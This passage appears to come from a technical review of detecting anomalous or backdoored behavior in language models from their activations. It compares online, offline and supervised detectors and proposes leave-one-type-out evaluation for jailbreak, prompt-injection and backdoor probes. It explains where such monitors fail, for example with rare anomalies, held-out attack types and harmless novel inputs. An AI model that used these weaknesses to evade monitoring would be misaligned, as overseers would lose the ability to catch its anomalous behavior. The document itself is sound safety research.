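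$$\tau(\tilde{x}) = \frac{\tilde{x}^\top Q\,\tilde{x}}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,(\tilde{\Sigma} - I)}{\lVert\tilde{\Sigma}\rVert_2 - 1}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{\Sigma}$ is the covariance of the rescaled batch and $\lVert\tilde{\Sigma}\rVert_2$ is the batch's largest variance in any direction. With $\alpha = 0$, all directions count equally and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. With a very large $\alpha$, only the direction of largest variance counts. Hayase and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$. In one of their tests, which had 250 poisoned images of two kinds, this setting left 30 poisoned images undetected, while the two extremes left 69 and 97.

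### Results

The table gives the mean AUROC after combining each detector's scores across layers. The first column of numbers comes from the paper, and the other two are averages of the paper's per-dataset results.

| Model | Detector | Access | All datasets | Arithmetic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.489 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Local outlier factor | Online | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.556 |
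| Llama 3.1 8B | Independent Mahalanobis distance on SAE features | Online | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.460 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Count of never-seen SAE features | Online | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.581 |
| Mistral 7B | Local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.998 | 0.725 |
| Mistral 7B | Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.885 |

The overall averages for Llama don't reflect performance on any of its tasks well. Every detector in the table is nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on questions about geography, science, sentiment and whether one sentence implies another. The local outlier factor has the best online average only because it does slightly better than chance on those questions.

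Some of the failures on Llama occurred because the model had no anomalous behavior to detect. EleutherAI measured how much each model's answers change when the name changes, and found that Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups on hemisphere, SciQ and the sentence-implication dataset (NLI). Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded cases without anomalous behavior, but their Llama averages match the mean over all ten datasets, including these three. Without the three, the average rises to 0.904 for quantum entropy, 0.857 for Mahalanobis distance, and between 0.843 and 0.846 for the local outlier factor and the two SAE scores, so the local outlier factor no longer leads.

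Llama had learned the faulty rule on the population and sentiment datasets, but Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.491 and 0.541 on them. EleutherAI concluded from such cases that a model can develop anomalous behavior that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it, and gave the work lower priority afterwards.

Another problem with SciQ is that "true" was the correct answer for more than 99% of the trusted set but less than 1% of the test set. With Llama, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.365 on SciQ, which means it tended to rank normal prompts as more suspicious than anomalous ones. This is probably because the normal test prompts differed from the trusted ones in a way unrelated to the faulty rule.

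On Mistral, the best online average was 0.852, from a feature set that uses no anomaly labels, although its name, "Probe", makes it easy to mistake for a supervised probe. The probe was trained to predict the model's answers on trusted data, and the features estimate how much changes inside the network could alter its predictions.

Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations scores 0.816 in the paper and 0.871 in the first update, and neither document explains the difference. Offline access therefore improves on this baseline by either 0.120 or 0.065. The gain also depends on the scoring rule, because two other offline methods, a likelihood ratio and a mixture of two Gaussians, averaged only 0.828 and 0.778.

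The misconception probe's average of 0.642 on Mistral covers only six datasets, because the paper gives no combined score for three of the arithmetic datasets. The probe did well on population (0.912) and hemisphere (0.842) but scored 0.408 on addition. Filling in the missing scores with the single-layer averages, which lie between 0.41 and 0.50, lowers the overall average to about 0.58. Labeled misconceptions were apparently a reasonable substitute for labels on some factual questions but useless on arithmetic.

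### Class separation

To find out why detection works on some tasks and not others, EleutherAI measured how far apart the two groups of test prompts lie at each layer:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two group means, and the denominator is the variance of all test activations, summed over directions. In the paper, no Mahalanobis detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with SciQ as the main exception. The earlier Gaussian example behaves similarly in 1,000 dimensions, with an AUROC of 0.56 at an $S$ of 0.009 and 0.93 at 0.098. The match is partly a coincidence, because it depends on the number of dimensions.

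On this measure, Llama separated the two groups less than Mistral did. How far apart the activations were was only weakly related to how far apart the outputs were, so a capable model that behaves in two distinct ways may not show it clearly in its activations.

A defender can't compute $S$, because doing so requires knowing which prompts are anomalous. EleutherAI tried the total variance of the model's outputs as a substitute that needs no such labels, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in $S$. A defender with only a trusted set would therefore have had little warning that a detector with perfect performance on addition would fail on sentiment.

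### SAE features against raw activations

The LessWrong post by Jenner and colleagues, *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, had proposed judging SAEs by whether simple anomaly detectors improve when they use SAE features. Johnston and colleagues' comparison runs that test fairly with regard to labels, since the detectors had the same trusted set and no labeled anomalies. SAE features gave no gain on Llama, where the two SAE scores averaged 0.729 and 0.737, against 0.741 and 0.762 for the two density detectors on raw activations.

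The result is less informative than it looks because the tasks left almost no room for a difference. On arithmetic, Mahalanobis distance on raw activations already scored 0.993, so the SAE could hardly improve on it. On the other five datasets, every online detector was near chance, and three of those datasets contained little or no anomalous behavior. Mistral would have been a better test, since the local outlier factor scored from 0.51 to 0.99 on its non-arithmetic datasets, but EleutherAI tested SAEs only on Llama.

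The correlation of 0.99 between the AUROCs of the never-seen-feature count and Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness, because any two detectors that succeed on arithmetic and fail elsewhere will correlate strongly. The combined results for the ten Llama datasets also have a correlation of 0.99, but among the five non-arithmetic datasets it is only 0.47. Five values near chance can't establish that the detectors disagree, but the drop shows that the high correlation comes mostly from the split between the two groups of tasks. The correlation also doesn't show whether the detectors miss the same anomalies, since two detectors can have the same AUROC and miss different ones.

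Two choices may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. EleutherAI had SAEs for only layers 23 and 29, while the best single layer for Mahalanobis distance on Llama was layer 10. The SAEs also came from the base model, so their dictionaries may lack features for behavior that the model acquired in fine-tuning. Results from the normalizing flows, which were also trained on the base model, give this second concern some support. Scoring prompts by the flow's learned density gave a mean AUROC of only 0.581, and 0.489 on addition, where most other detectors were nearly perfect. EleutherAI suspected that the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had shifted the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. Performance recovered when prompts were scored by the Mahalanobis distance of the flow's output from the trusted set. Both SAE scores also used the trusted set, so a general shift of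 this kind is unlikely to have hurt them as much. EleutherAI did not test a dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model or SAE reconstruction error.

Features from attribution patching did change the results. This method estimates how much the model's output would change if part of its internal activity were replaced, for instance by its average. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the local outlier factor on these estimates had a correlation of only 0.60 with that of Mahalanobis distance on activations. On Mistral's NLI dataset, the local outlier factor scored 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attribution estimates. On average, attribution estimates did no better than activations, and simply combining the two did not help. Still, the NLI example shows that information beyond the activation vector, which an SAE only rewrites, can reveal an anomaly that detectors on activations miss.

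### The missing supervised ceiling

Neither Johnston and colleagues nor Mallen and colleagues report a probe trained on anomaly labels. The experiments therefore compare unsupervised detectors with each other and don't show how much better a supervised probe would perform.

Such a probe would also help explain the failures. When a detector scores 0.49, either the activations at that layer do not distinguish the two modes, or they differ along a direction to which the detector gives no special weight. Low class separation doesn't show which explanation is right, because in the Gaussian example an ideal probe still does well at an $S$ below 0.01. If a probe trained on many labels also stayed near 0.50, the problem would be the model or the layer, and better unsupervised detectors would not help.

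The offline results show that the online detectors missed usable information in the activations on both models' sentiment datasets. On Mistral's, the local outlier factor scored 0.658 online and quantum entropy scored 0.975 offline, without any anomaly labels. On Llama's, quantum entropy scored 0.789 against 0.541 for Mahalanobis distance. On Llama's population dataset, quantum entropy scored 0.538, so it is still unclear whether the activations contained a signal that the online detectors missed.

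To supply the ceiling, a researcher could train a probe on the trusted set and the easy questions with Bob-like names that EleutherAI had set aside, then test it on the same hard questions. The probe's training data would then differ from the test data in names, questions and difficulty, just as the trusted set does. The anomaly type would still be the same in training and test, so the result would give a ceiling for a known anomaly but no evidence about unknown ones.

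### When anomalies are rare in the batch

Hayase and colleagues designed their method for a defender who has no trusted set and faces rare anomalies. As Johnston and colleagues note, the quirky experiments instead provide a trusted set, and anomalies are common. This matters for the offline results because a detector can find the anomalous direction in a batch only if the anomalies noticeably change the batch's overall statistics.

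A simplified offline detector shows how quickly the advantage can disappear. It subtracts the trusted mean from the mean of the test batch and scores inputs along the resulting direction. If a share $p$ of the batch is anomalous, with a shift of size $\delta$, the batch mean moves by $p\delta$. The random error of the mean has a length of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ inputs in $d$ dimensions. For a known trusted mean and the Gaussian activations used earlier, the AUROC is approximately

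$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{p\,\delta^2}{\sqrt{2\,(p^2\delta^2 + d/n)}}\right)$$

The following values are for $d = 1000$, $\delta = 3$ and a batch of 10,000 inputs.

| Share of anomalies in the batch | Anomalies | Offline detector | Mahalanobis distance, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

When half the batch is anomalous, the detector does as well as an ideal probe. When only 1% is anomalous, nearly all of the benefit is gone, and at 0.1% the online detector is better. A larger batch helps, but in this formula, keeping the same AUROC when anomalies are ten times rarer requires a batch a hundred times larger.

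Hayase and colleagues observed a similar loss with image classifiers. An earlier defense, which scores each training image only along the direction of largest variance, worked when at least 512 poisoned images were mixed with 5,000 clean ones of the same class. With 64 to 256, it failed to remove the backdoor. Their own method worked across the whole range, so a better score can reduce the number of poisoned images a defense needs to work. But even 64 images are more than 1% of that class, which would be a high share of anomalies in the ordinary traffic a monitor checks.

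Harmless differences between the trusted set and the batch make rare anomalies even harder to find. In Mistral's layer 16 activations on the population dataset, EleutherAI found that the direction with the most variance separated anomalous prompts from normal ones, and the direction with the second most separated trusted prompts from normal test prompts. If there were only a few anomalies, the second direction would probably have more variance than the first, and an offline detector would then give most weight to the harmless difference between easy and hard questions.

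The number of anomaly types also matters. Bob follows one faulty rule per dataset, so the anomalies in a batch may all point in roughly the same direction. EleutherAI expected offline access to help less when a model has more anomalous modes than there are anomalous examples, because each example could be a new type. The 0.936 on Mistral is therefore a result for common anomalies of a single kind. To apply it to rare incidents, a researcher would have to repeat the test with anomalies making up 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the batch, and with several faulty rules mixed.

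## Splits that keep whole anomaly types out of training

Researchers usually split their anomalies at random, training on most of them and testing on the rest. In jailbreak and backdoor datasets, a single template or trigger can produce hundreds of prompts, so nearly every test anomaly has near-copies in the training data. A probe can score well by recognizing the template or trigger, while a density detector gains nothing from the near-copies. Removing exact duplicates does not help much, since prompts that share a template can contain different requests.

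The earlier Gaussian example shows how much the split can matter. Suppose there are six equally common anomaly types in 1,000 dimensions, and each shifts activations by three standard deviations in its own direction, at right angles to the other five. A random split puts all six types in training. With unlimited labels, the best linear probe then points along the sum of the six directions. Its cosine with each direction is $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41, and its AUROC on each type is 0.81. If the split instead holds out one type, the probe's cosine with that type's direction is zero and its AUROC on that type is 0.50, below the 0.56 that Mahalanobis distance gets with either split.

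### The nested procedure

Leave-one-type-out evaluation keeps every example of one type out of training and tuning. The tuning part is easy to get wrong. Choosing a layer on the held-out type would use its labels, while choosing it on a random sample of the training types favors layers that are good at recognizing familiar types. The nested procedure solves both problems by holding out a second type for tuning:

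1. Sort the anomalies into types. Divide the benign inputs into four parts, for fitting, tuning, calibration and testing.
2. Set one type aside for testing.
3. Set a second type aside for tuning. For each candidate setting, such as a layer or a penalty strength, fit the probe on the remaining types and the benign fitting data. Measure how well it separates the tuning type from the benign tuning data.
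4. Repeat step 3 until every type except the test type has served as the tuning type. Choose the setting with the best average result.
5. Refit the probe with that setting on all types except the test type.
6. Set the threshold on the benign calibration data, for example so that 1% of them exceed it.
7. Score the test type and the benign test data, and record the results for that type.
8. Return to step 2 with the next type, until each has been the test type once.

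The researcher follows the same steps for the unsupervised detector but fits it only on benign data. The anomaly types therefore matter only in step 4, where the researcher chooses the settings with the best average result on the same tuning types. The labels for those types count toward the detector's label budget, so this step is not available at a budget of zero.

### A worked example with six types

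Call the types A to F, and suppose F is the test type. The researcher has to choose between two layers, and the five tuning rounds give these AUROCs:

| Tuning type | Types used for fitting | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| B | A, C, D, E | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| C | A, B, D, E | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| D | A, B, C, E | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| E | A, B, C, D | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.84 |

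The researcher chooses layer 20, refits the probe on A to E, sets the threshold and scores F. With a random validation sample from A to E, the researcher might have chosen layer 12, because the probe would have seen examples of D and E in training.

With ten candidate settings, each test type needs 5 × 10 tuning fits and one final fit, so six test types need 306 fits. A probe fitted on A to D can be used both when E is the tuning type and F is the test type, and when E and F are swapped. If both cases use the same benign fitting data, half of the tuning fits are therefore redundant, and 156 fits are enough. A density detector needs only ten fits, one per setting, because its fit doesn't depend on which anomaly type the researcher holds out.

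The results should include a score for each anomaly type as well as the average. With six types, the average is calculated from six scores, however many prompts each type contains.

### What counts as a type

How strict the procedure is depends on how types are defined. If A and B are two versions of the same template, holding out A still leaves near-copies of A in training. Researchers can group anomalies in at least four ways, and each tests something different.

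| Grouping | Example of a held-out group | Question the test answers | What may remain in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | One backdoor trigger or jailbreak method | Does the method detect a new attack? | Similar wording, or the same underlying requests |
| Dataset | All prompts from one source | Does the method work on data from elsewhere? | The same kind of attack from other sources |
| Wording | A cluster of similar texts | Does the method tolerate new phrasing? | The same attack in other words |
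| Mechanism | Anomalies that affect the model in the same way | Does the method detect a new internal effect? | Similar texts that affect the model differently |

Cause is the best default, because a defender who has never seen a trigger has no examples of it from any source. The researcher should then check for overlap in the other three respects. If two types share a template, they belong in one group. If several jailbreak families disguise the same 100 harmful requests, a probe tested on a held-out family has already trained on those requests in another disguise. The researcher should therefore split the requests too, and test the held-out family only on requests that don't appear in training.

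Grouping anomalies by mechanism is appealing but difficult, since it requires knowing what they do inside the model. Min and colleagues, whose detector scores every layer, report preliminary evidence that jailbreaks cause their largest deviations in early layers, prompt injections in middle layers and backdoors in late layers. (A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model processes, such as an email.) However, text instructions injected into a question about code caused their largest deviations in late layers on three of four models. Finding these layer patterns also required labeled anomalies, so it is easier to use them to describe anomaly types afterwards than to define the types beforehand.

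### Near and far novelty

A held-out anomaly type can resemble the training types closely (near novelty) or hardly at all (far novelty), and which method scores higher can depend on a benchmark's mix of the two.

The clearest comparison comes from outside language models. In *Spectrum Anomaly Detection in OFDMA Systems*, Schösser, Salehi and colleagues (2026) simulated a factory's wireless network with five types of jammers (transmitters that interfere with legitimate signals). They trained a supervised classifier on all five types, then retrained it with each type in turn left out of both training and validation. The unsupervised detector was an autoencoder trained on normal signals, with reconstruction error as the anomaly score. The table gives the AUROC for each type.

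| Jammer type | Supervised, type included | Supervised, type held out | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.926 |
| Sweep | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.973 |
| Random hop | 0.990 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Deceptive | 0.940 | 0.751 | 0.886 |
| Pilot | 0.935 | 0.747 | 0.879 |
| Average | 0.971 | 0.884 | 0.926 |

The supervised classifier does best on every jammer type when it has labels for that type. Sweep and random-hop jammers both send narrow signals that change frequency, so examples of one help the classifier detect the other, and leaving one out lowers its score only slightly. Leaving out deceptive or pilot jammers, which both follow the timing of legitimate signals, lowers the score by almost 0.19, even though the other type is still in training. A person would probably group these two types together, so a similarity that people can describe does not guarantee near novelty.

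On average, the unsupervised detector beats the classifier by 0.042 when the type is missing from training. The standard error of that difference across the five types is about 0.04, so the result could easily change with another set of jammers. Testing more signals of the same five types would not reduce this uncertainty. The comparison also favors the unsupervised side because Schösser and colleagues evaluated two other unsupervised detectors and left them out of the paper for having a clearly lower AUROC on most types. This choice used labels for the tested types, which the procedure above does not allow.

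The most direct test on new jailbreak types was of text classifiers, which did not use the activations of the model under attack. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) grouped prompts by strategy, such as role play or an appeal to ethics. Their classifiers used word frequencies, token sequences or BERT, a small language model. With random splits, a fine-tuned BERT classifier had an average AUROC of 0.997 and missed 1.7% of jailbreaks. When the researchers held out each of five types in turn, its AUROC stayed between 0.99 and 1.00, and it missed between 0% and 8% of jailbreaks.

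These results are weaker evidence that labels generalize to new types than they look, because most of the held-out types were similar to types still in training. Three of the five belong to a single broader group, so when one of them was held out, the other two stayed in training. Appeals to ethics, which Hawkins and colleagues call the most distinct strategy, had the 8% miss rate. Many of the type labels came from classifiers that were just over 80% accurate, so some examples of a held-out type probably stayed in training under another label. The study also has no unsupervised detector for comparison.

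### Holding out a dataset

Many papers combine several public datasets, and the simplest label for anomaly type is then the name of the source dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much grouping by source changes probe results. The benchmark has 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The probe is a logistic regression on the residual stream at the end of the user's message.

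Fomin first ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and test data. Fomin then merged two similar datasets and held out one dataset at a time. The table gives the AUROC over all test predictions.

| Model | Cross-validation | Dataset held out | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
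| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four models look equally good under cross-validation but differ clearly when whole datasets are held out. The drop in accuracy varies even more between individual datasets. On Llama, the probe's accuracy on the jayavibhav dataset was 94.5% when it had trained on other prompts from the same dataset, and 69.1% when the whole dataset was held out. For the safeguard dataset, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%.

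One likely reason for the drop is that a probe can learn to recognize datasets. Six of the 17 datasets in the held-out test contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so identifying any of these datasets reveals the label. Source identity then works like the name "Alice" in the first quirky-model experiments. A classifier trained to name the dataset was right 96.6% of the time using SAE features and 89.1% using raw activations, while guessing among 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. But single-label datasets can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

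Fomin also looked for individual SAE features that act as shortcuts. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is missing, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. At a retention of 0.1, the feature loses nine tenths of its weight when a single dataset is removed. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, and these made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The cutoff is arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share on Llama from 14% to 56%.

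The shortcuts show that the probe depends on its sources, but they may not cause the drop. Removing all of them on Llama changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, and Fomin makes no causal claim. Removing the 16 directions in raw activations that best predict the dataset lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one prompt-injection dataset and fell by 34.4 points on another, so some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps detect attacks. None of the seven attempted remedies came close to closing the gap.

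Part of the drop may come from how Fomin combined the scores. Under the held-out test, a different probe scores each dataset, and the AUROC compares a malicious prompt from one dataset with a benign prompt from another. If one probe gives generally higher scores, some of these comparisons come out wrong even when both probes rank their own dataset well. The best threshold for single datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, which suggests that the probes' scales differ. But this can't explain the whole drop, because the AUROC was only 0.655 on the prompt-injection dataset BIPIA, where a single probe scored all the prompts. The nested procedure avoids the problem because the same probe scores both the held-out type and the benign test data.

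Tuning was not nested either. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose the layer and token position with the best accuracy on the held-out datasets, so the true drop could be somewhat larger. A researcher who tunes without the test dataset can miss large differences between layers. On Llama, the probe's accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1% at layer 31 and 14.2% at layer 25, although its average accuracy on the other 16 datasets was similar at the two layers (85.0% and 84.2%). Fully nested tuning over the seven combinations of layer and position that Fomin tried on Llama would need 969 distinct fits, or about 81 hours of computing at five minutes per fit.

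These results show that published AUROCs near 0.99 can greatly overstate how well a probe handles new sources, but not whether an unsupervised detector would do better. The paper includes a baseline based on Mahalanobis distance, which had an accuracy of 76.0% on Llama, against 81.8% for logistic regression. This baseline is also supervised, because it measures distance to the centers of both the malicious and the benign prompts and so uses the same labels as the probe.

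### A new dataset and a new kind of misbehavior

Holding out a dataset tests whether a probe works on a new source, but the probe may have been trained on the same kind of misbehavior from other sources. For example, AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, so a probe can still learn to detect them from AdvBench when HarmBench is held out. Fomin therefore also held out whole categories. The table gives the accuracy on Llama.

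| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Prompt injections in outside material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Holding out the harmful-request category lowers performance on it by another 26.5 points. Performance on the other attack categories barely changes, but the probe probably still saw jailbreaks in training when Fomin's jailbreak category was held out. That category consists of two datasets, and two of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks. The result therefore doesn't show that the probe can detect jailbreaks without having seen any. Holding out a type of misbehavior completely requires a type label for every prompt, because a dataset can contain several types, some of which also appear in other datasets.

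Holding out more data doesn't always make the test harder. Accuracy on llmail, a set of injections in emails, rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also left out of training. The probe had apparently learned something about injections from those datasets that was wrong for llmail. A dataset can also differ from the training data more than its category suggests. With one dataset held out at a time, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench.

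Duplicates can also occur across datasets. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all benign, had exact copies in another dataset. When one dataset is held out, those copies remain in the training data, so the measured false-positive rates on the benign datasets may be slightly too low. Researchers should search for duplicates across the whole collection before splitting it.

Which grouping to use depends on the defender's situation. A company that knows about prompt injections but expects them in new formats should hold out whole datasets. A defender who worries about a kind of misbehavior that has never occurred before should hold out all examples of one kind, from every source. A probe that has passed only the first test may still miss a new kind of misbehavior.

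### A layerwise detector and its supervised baselines

Min and colleagues report two comparisons with supervised methods, one with labels for the tested attack and one without. Their detector, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, measures how much each layer changes the activation at the last token of the prompt. If $h_\ell$ is the activation entering layer $\ell$, the change is $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, and its score is

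$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on 200 clean prompts. The detector standardizes the layer scores and computes a Mahalanobis distance across them. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so this distance needs only a 32-by-32 covariance matrix, which 200 prompts are enough to estimate with some regularization. The final threshold is set to flag 10% of clean prompts.

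The first comparison was with LLMScan, an existing supervised detector. LLMScan measures how the model's output changes when it skips a layer and how its attention changes when a dummy replaces a token, then trains a small neural network on these measurements. Min and colleagues trained a separate network for each model and attack on a random 70% of the examples and tested it on the other 30%. The second comparison used ordinary classifiers trained on the detector's own layer scores, with each backdoor attack held out in turn.

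| | LLMScan | Classifier on layer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | Three kinds of jailbreak, plain harmful requests | Backdoors |
| Models | Four | Llama 3 8B only |
| Tested attack in training | Yes | No |
| Metric | AUROC | Share of attacks that still succeed |
| Supervised result | 0.98 to 1.00 | 5.6% |
| Unsupervised result | 0.65 to 1.00 | 9.4% |
| False-positive rates matched | Not needed for AUROC | Cannot be confirmed |

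LLMScan scored at least 0.99, after rounding, in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and attack. Its average lead over the unsupervised detector ranged from 0.16 on Llama 3 8B to 0.03 on Qwen 2.5 14B. Two of the jailbreak sets had only 50 prompts each, so the random split left about 15 from each for testing. One of these sets consists of prompts built from role-play templates, and LLMScan may have reached an AUROC of 1.000 on it largely by recognizing the templates. The harmful requests without a jailbreak are a better test of what labels add, because they share no jailbreak template. On these requests, LLMScan scored 0.986 with Llama and the unsupervised detector scored 0.647. The labels may not account for this whole gap, because the two methods also use different measurements of the model.

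The second comparison isolates the effect of the labels better, since both methods start from the same layer scores. The best of four classifiers let 5.6% of attacks succeed, so labels for other backdoors seem to have helped with the one left out of training. But Min and colleagues don't report that classifier's false-positive rate. The unsupervised detector flagged about 12% of clean prompts. If the classifier flagged 20%, it could have caught more attacks just because its threshold was lower.

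The 9.4% also depends heavily on one of the 14 backdoored models. That model behaved as if triggered even on clean prompts, and 77% of its attacks got past the unsupervised detector. Without it, the average is 4.2%. Min and colleagues don't say whether the classifier's average includes this model. A classifier that missed 77% of the attacks on this model and none on the others would average 5.5%, almost exactly the reported 5.6%. If the classifier's average includes this model, it should be compared with 9.4%, and the classifier did better. If not, it should be compared with 4.2%, and the unsupervised detector did better.

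Both the supervised and unsupervised results may have benefited from labels for the tested attacks. Reporting the best of four classifiers means using the held-out attacks to choose the classifier, unless a nested procedure made the choice. On the unsupervised side, Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals on Llama and found that the change between layers best separated triggered from clean prompts. If that comparison guided the design, labeled backdoors helped to choose the detector. This would affect the results on Gemma and Qwen less, and there the detector let only 0.7% to 1.3% of attacks succeed, again excluding one faulty model.

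The two comparisons differ in their anomalies, models, measurements and metrics as well as their labels, so they don't show that withholding the attack type is why the supervised method was nearly perfect in one and only slightly better than an unsupervised detector in the other. To measure the effect of the labels, a researcher could train the classifier on the layer scores twice for each backdoor attack, once with examples of that attack and once without. Both versions should have the same number of labeled anomalies, and both should be compared with the unsupervised score on the same test prompts, at thresholds that flag the same share of clean prompts.

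## Harmless novelty and the choice of threshold

Leave-one-type-out evaluation tests for a weakness of supervised probes, which may miss anomalies unlike those in their training data. Unsupervised detectors can raise false alarms, because they flag whatever differs from the trusted set and most unfamiliar inputs in ordinary use are harmless. A user who writes in Polish or pastes in a very long document may produce activations unlike any in the trusted set. If all the benign test inputs come from the same source as the trusted set, the comparison won't measure how often a detector flags such inputs.

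### A novelty detector that passes for a harm detector

A researcher can separate novelty from harm with a two-by-two design, in which each test input is either familiar or new, and either harmless or harmful. Familiar inputs are similar in topic, language and format to the trusted set, which is the benign data that all the methods receive. In the example below, the trusted set consists of English coding questions, each group has four test inputs, and the scores are invented.

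| Group | Example | Novelty detector | Harm detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, harmless | English coding questions | 1.0, 2.3, 2.6, 3.9 | 1.1, 2.0, 3.2, 7.0 |
| New, harmless | Cooking questions in Polish | 5.8, 7.1, 7.5, 8.8 | 1.4, 2.2, 2.9, 7.3 |
| Familiar, harmful | English coding questions with a harmful purpose | 1.4, 2.0, 3.0, 3.4 | 6.1, 8.0, 8.8, 9.5 |
| New, harmful | Harmful requests in Polish | 6.2, 6.9, 7.9, 8.3 | 5.9, 7.8, 8.6, 9.1 |

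The AUROC depends on which groups the researcher compares:

| Comparison | Novelty detector | Harm detector |
|---|---|---|
| New harmful against familiar harmless | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| New harmful against new harmless | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Familiar harmful against familiar harmless | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Familiar harmful against new harmless | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| All harmful against all harmless | 0.50 | 0.94 |

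A benchmark that takes its benign test inputs from the same source as the trusted set, and its anomalies from elsewhere, only compares familiar harmless inputs with unfamiliar anomalies. The novelty detector wins this comparison, although its scores contain no information about harm. At a threshold of 5.0, it flags all of the new harmless inputs and none of the familiar inputs, including the harmful ones.

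Researchers should report results for each group separately, because the overall AUROC depends on how many inputs each group contains. The new harmless and new harmful inputs should also match in language, length and format, so that a detector can't use those differences to separate them. Some datasets, such as SGXSTest, already pair harmless and harmful prompts with almost the same meaning.

### Which harmless inputs to include

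The benign test data should include new topics, languages and formats, because scores can shift even between ordinary tasks. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor detector that measures how often a model accepts the words a smaller model proposes. The normal acceptance rate differed between chat, mathematics, code and summarization, so a threshold set on one task could be badly wrong for another. On average, prompts with a backdoor trigger still scored far below clean prompts from every task. The detector therefore needed a new threshold for each task, but no retraining.

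When the kind of text changes, the share of inputs that a fixed threshold flags can fall as well as rise. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set an activation probe's threshold so that 10% of positions in a general text collection exceeded it. On other kinds of text, the share ranged from 3.8% for answers full of numbers to 12.7% for chat instructions. These are not false-positive rates, because there were no labels showing which positions contained memorized text. A lower share means fewer false alarms, but a threshold too strict for the traffic may also miss anomalies.

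New difficulty levels belong in the test data too, since hard but normal questions had already misled detectors in the quirky-model experiments.

Curated datasets don't cover everything users type, so the test data should also include real user traffic, some of it from after the calibration period. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies monitors designed to detect attempts to copy a model through its answers. Thresholds set at a nominal 1% FPR on early weeks of traffic flagged 12% of later normal weeks. These monitors use query patterns rather than activations, but a change in what users ask could affect both kinds of monitor.

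The last group is harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a student's question about how a computer virus spreads. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) calls this "pseudo-harm". In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a prompt-injection detector was nearly perfect on test data similar to its training data but flagged 31.4% of harmless security-related inputs from other sources. These inputs scored near the top of the range, so no threshold could have prevented the false positives. Such prompts are also hard for supervised methods, because a probe may have learned to react to alarming words.

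### A detector trained on benign data alone

The clearest published example of harmless novelty concerns vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tests JailDAM, an earlier jailbreak detector. JailDAM trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, on benign data only and uses the reconstruction error as its anomaly score. The autoencoder's inputs are embeddings from CLIP, a separate image-and-text model, so the result is stronger evidence about training on benign data alone than about the monitored model's activations.

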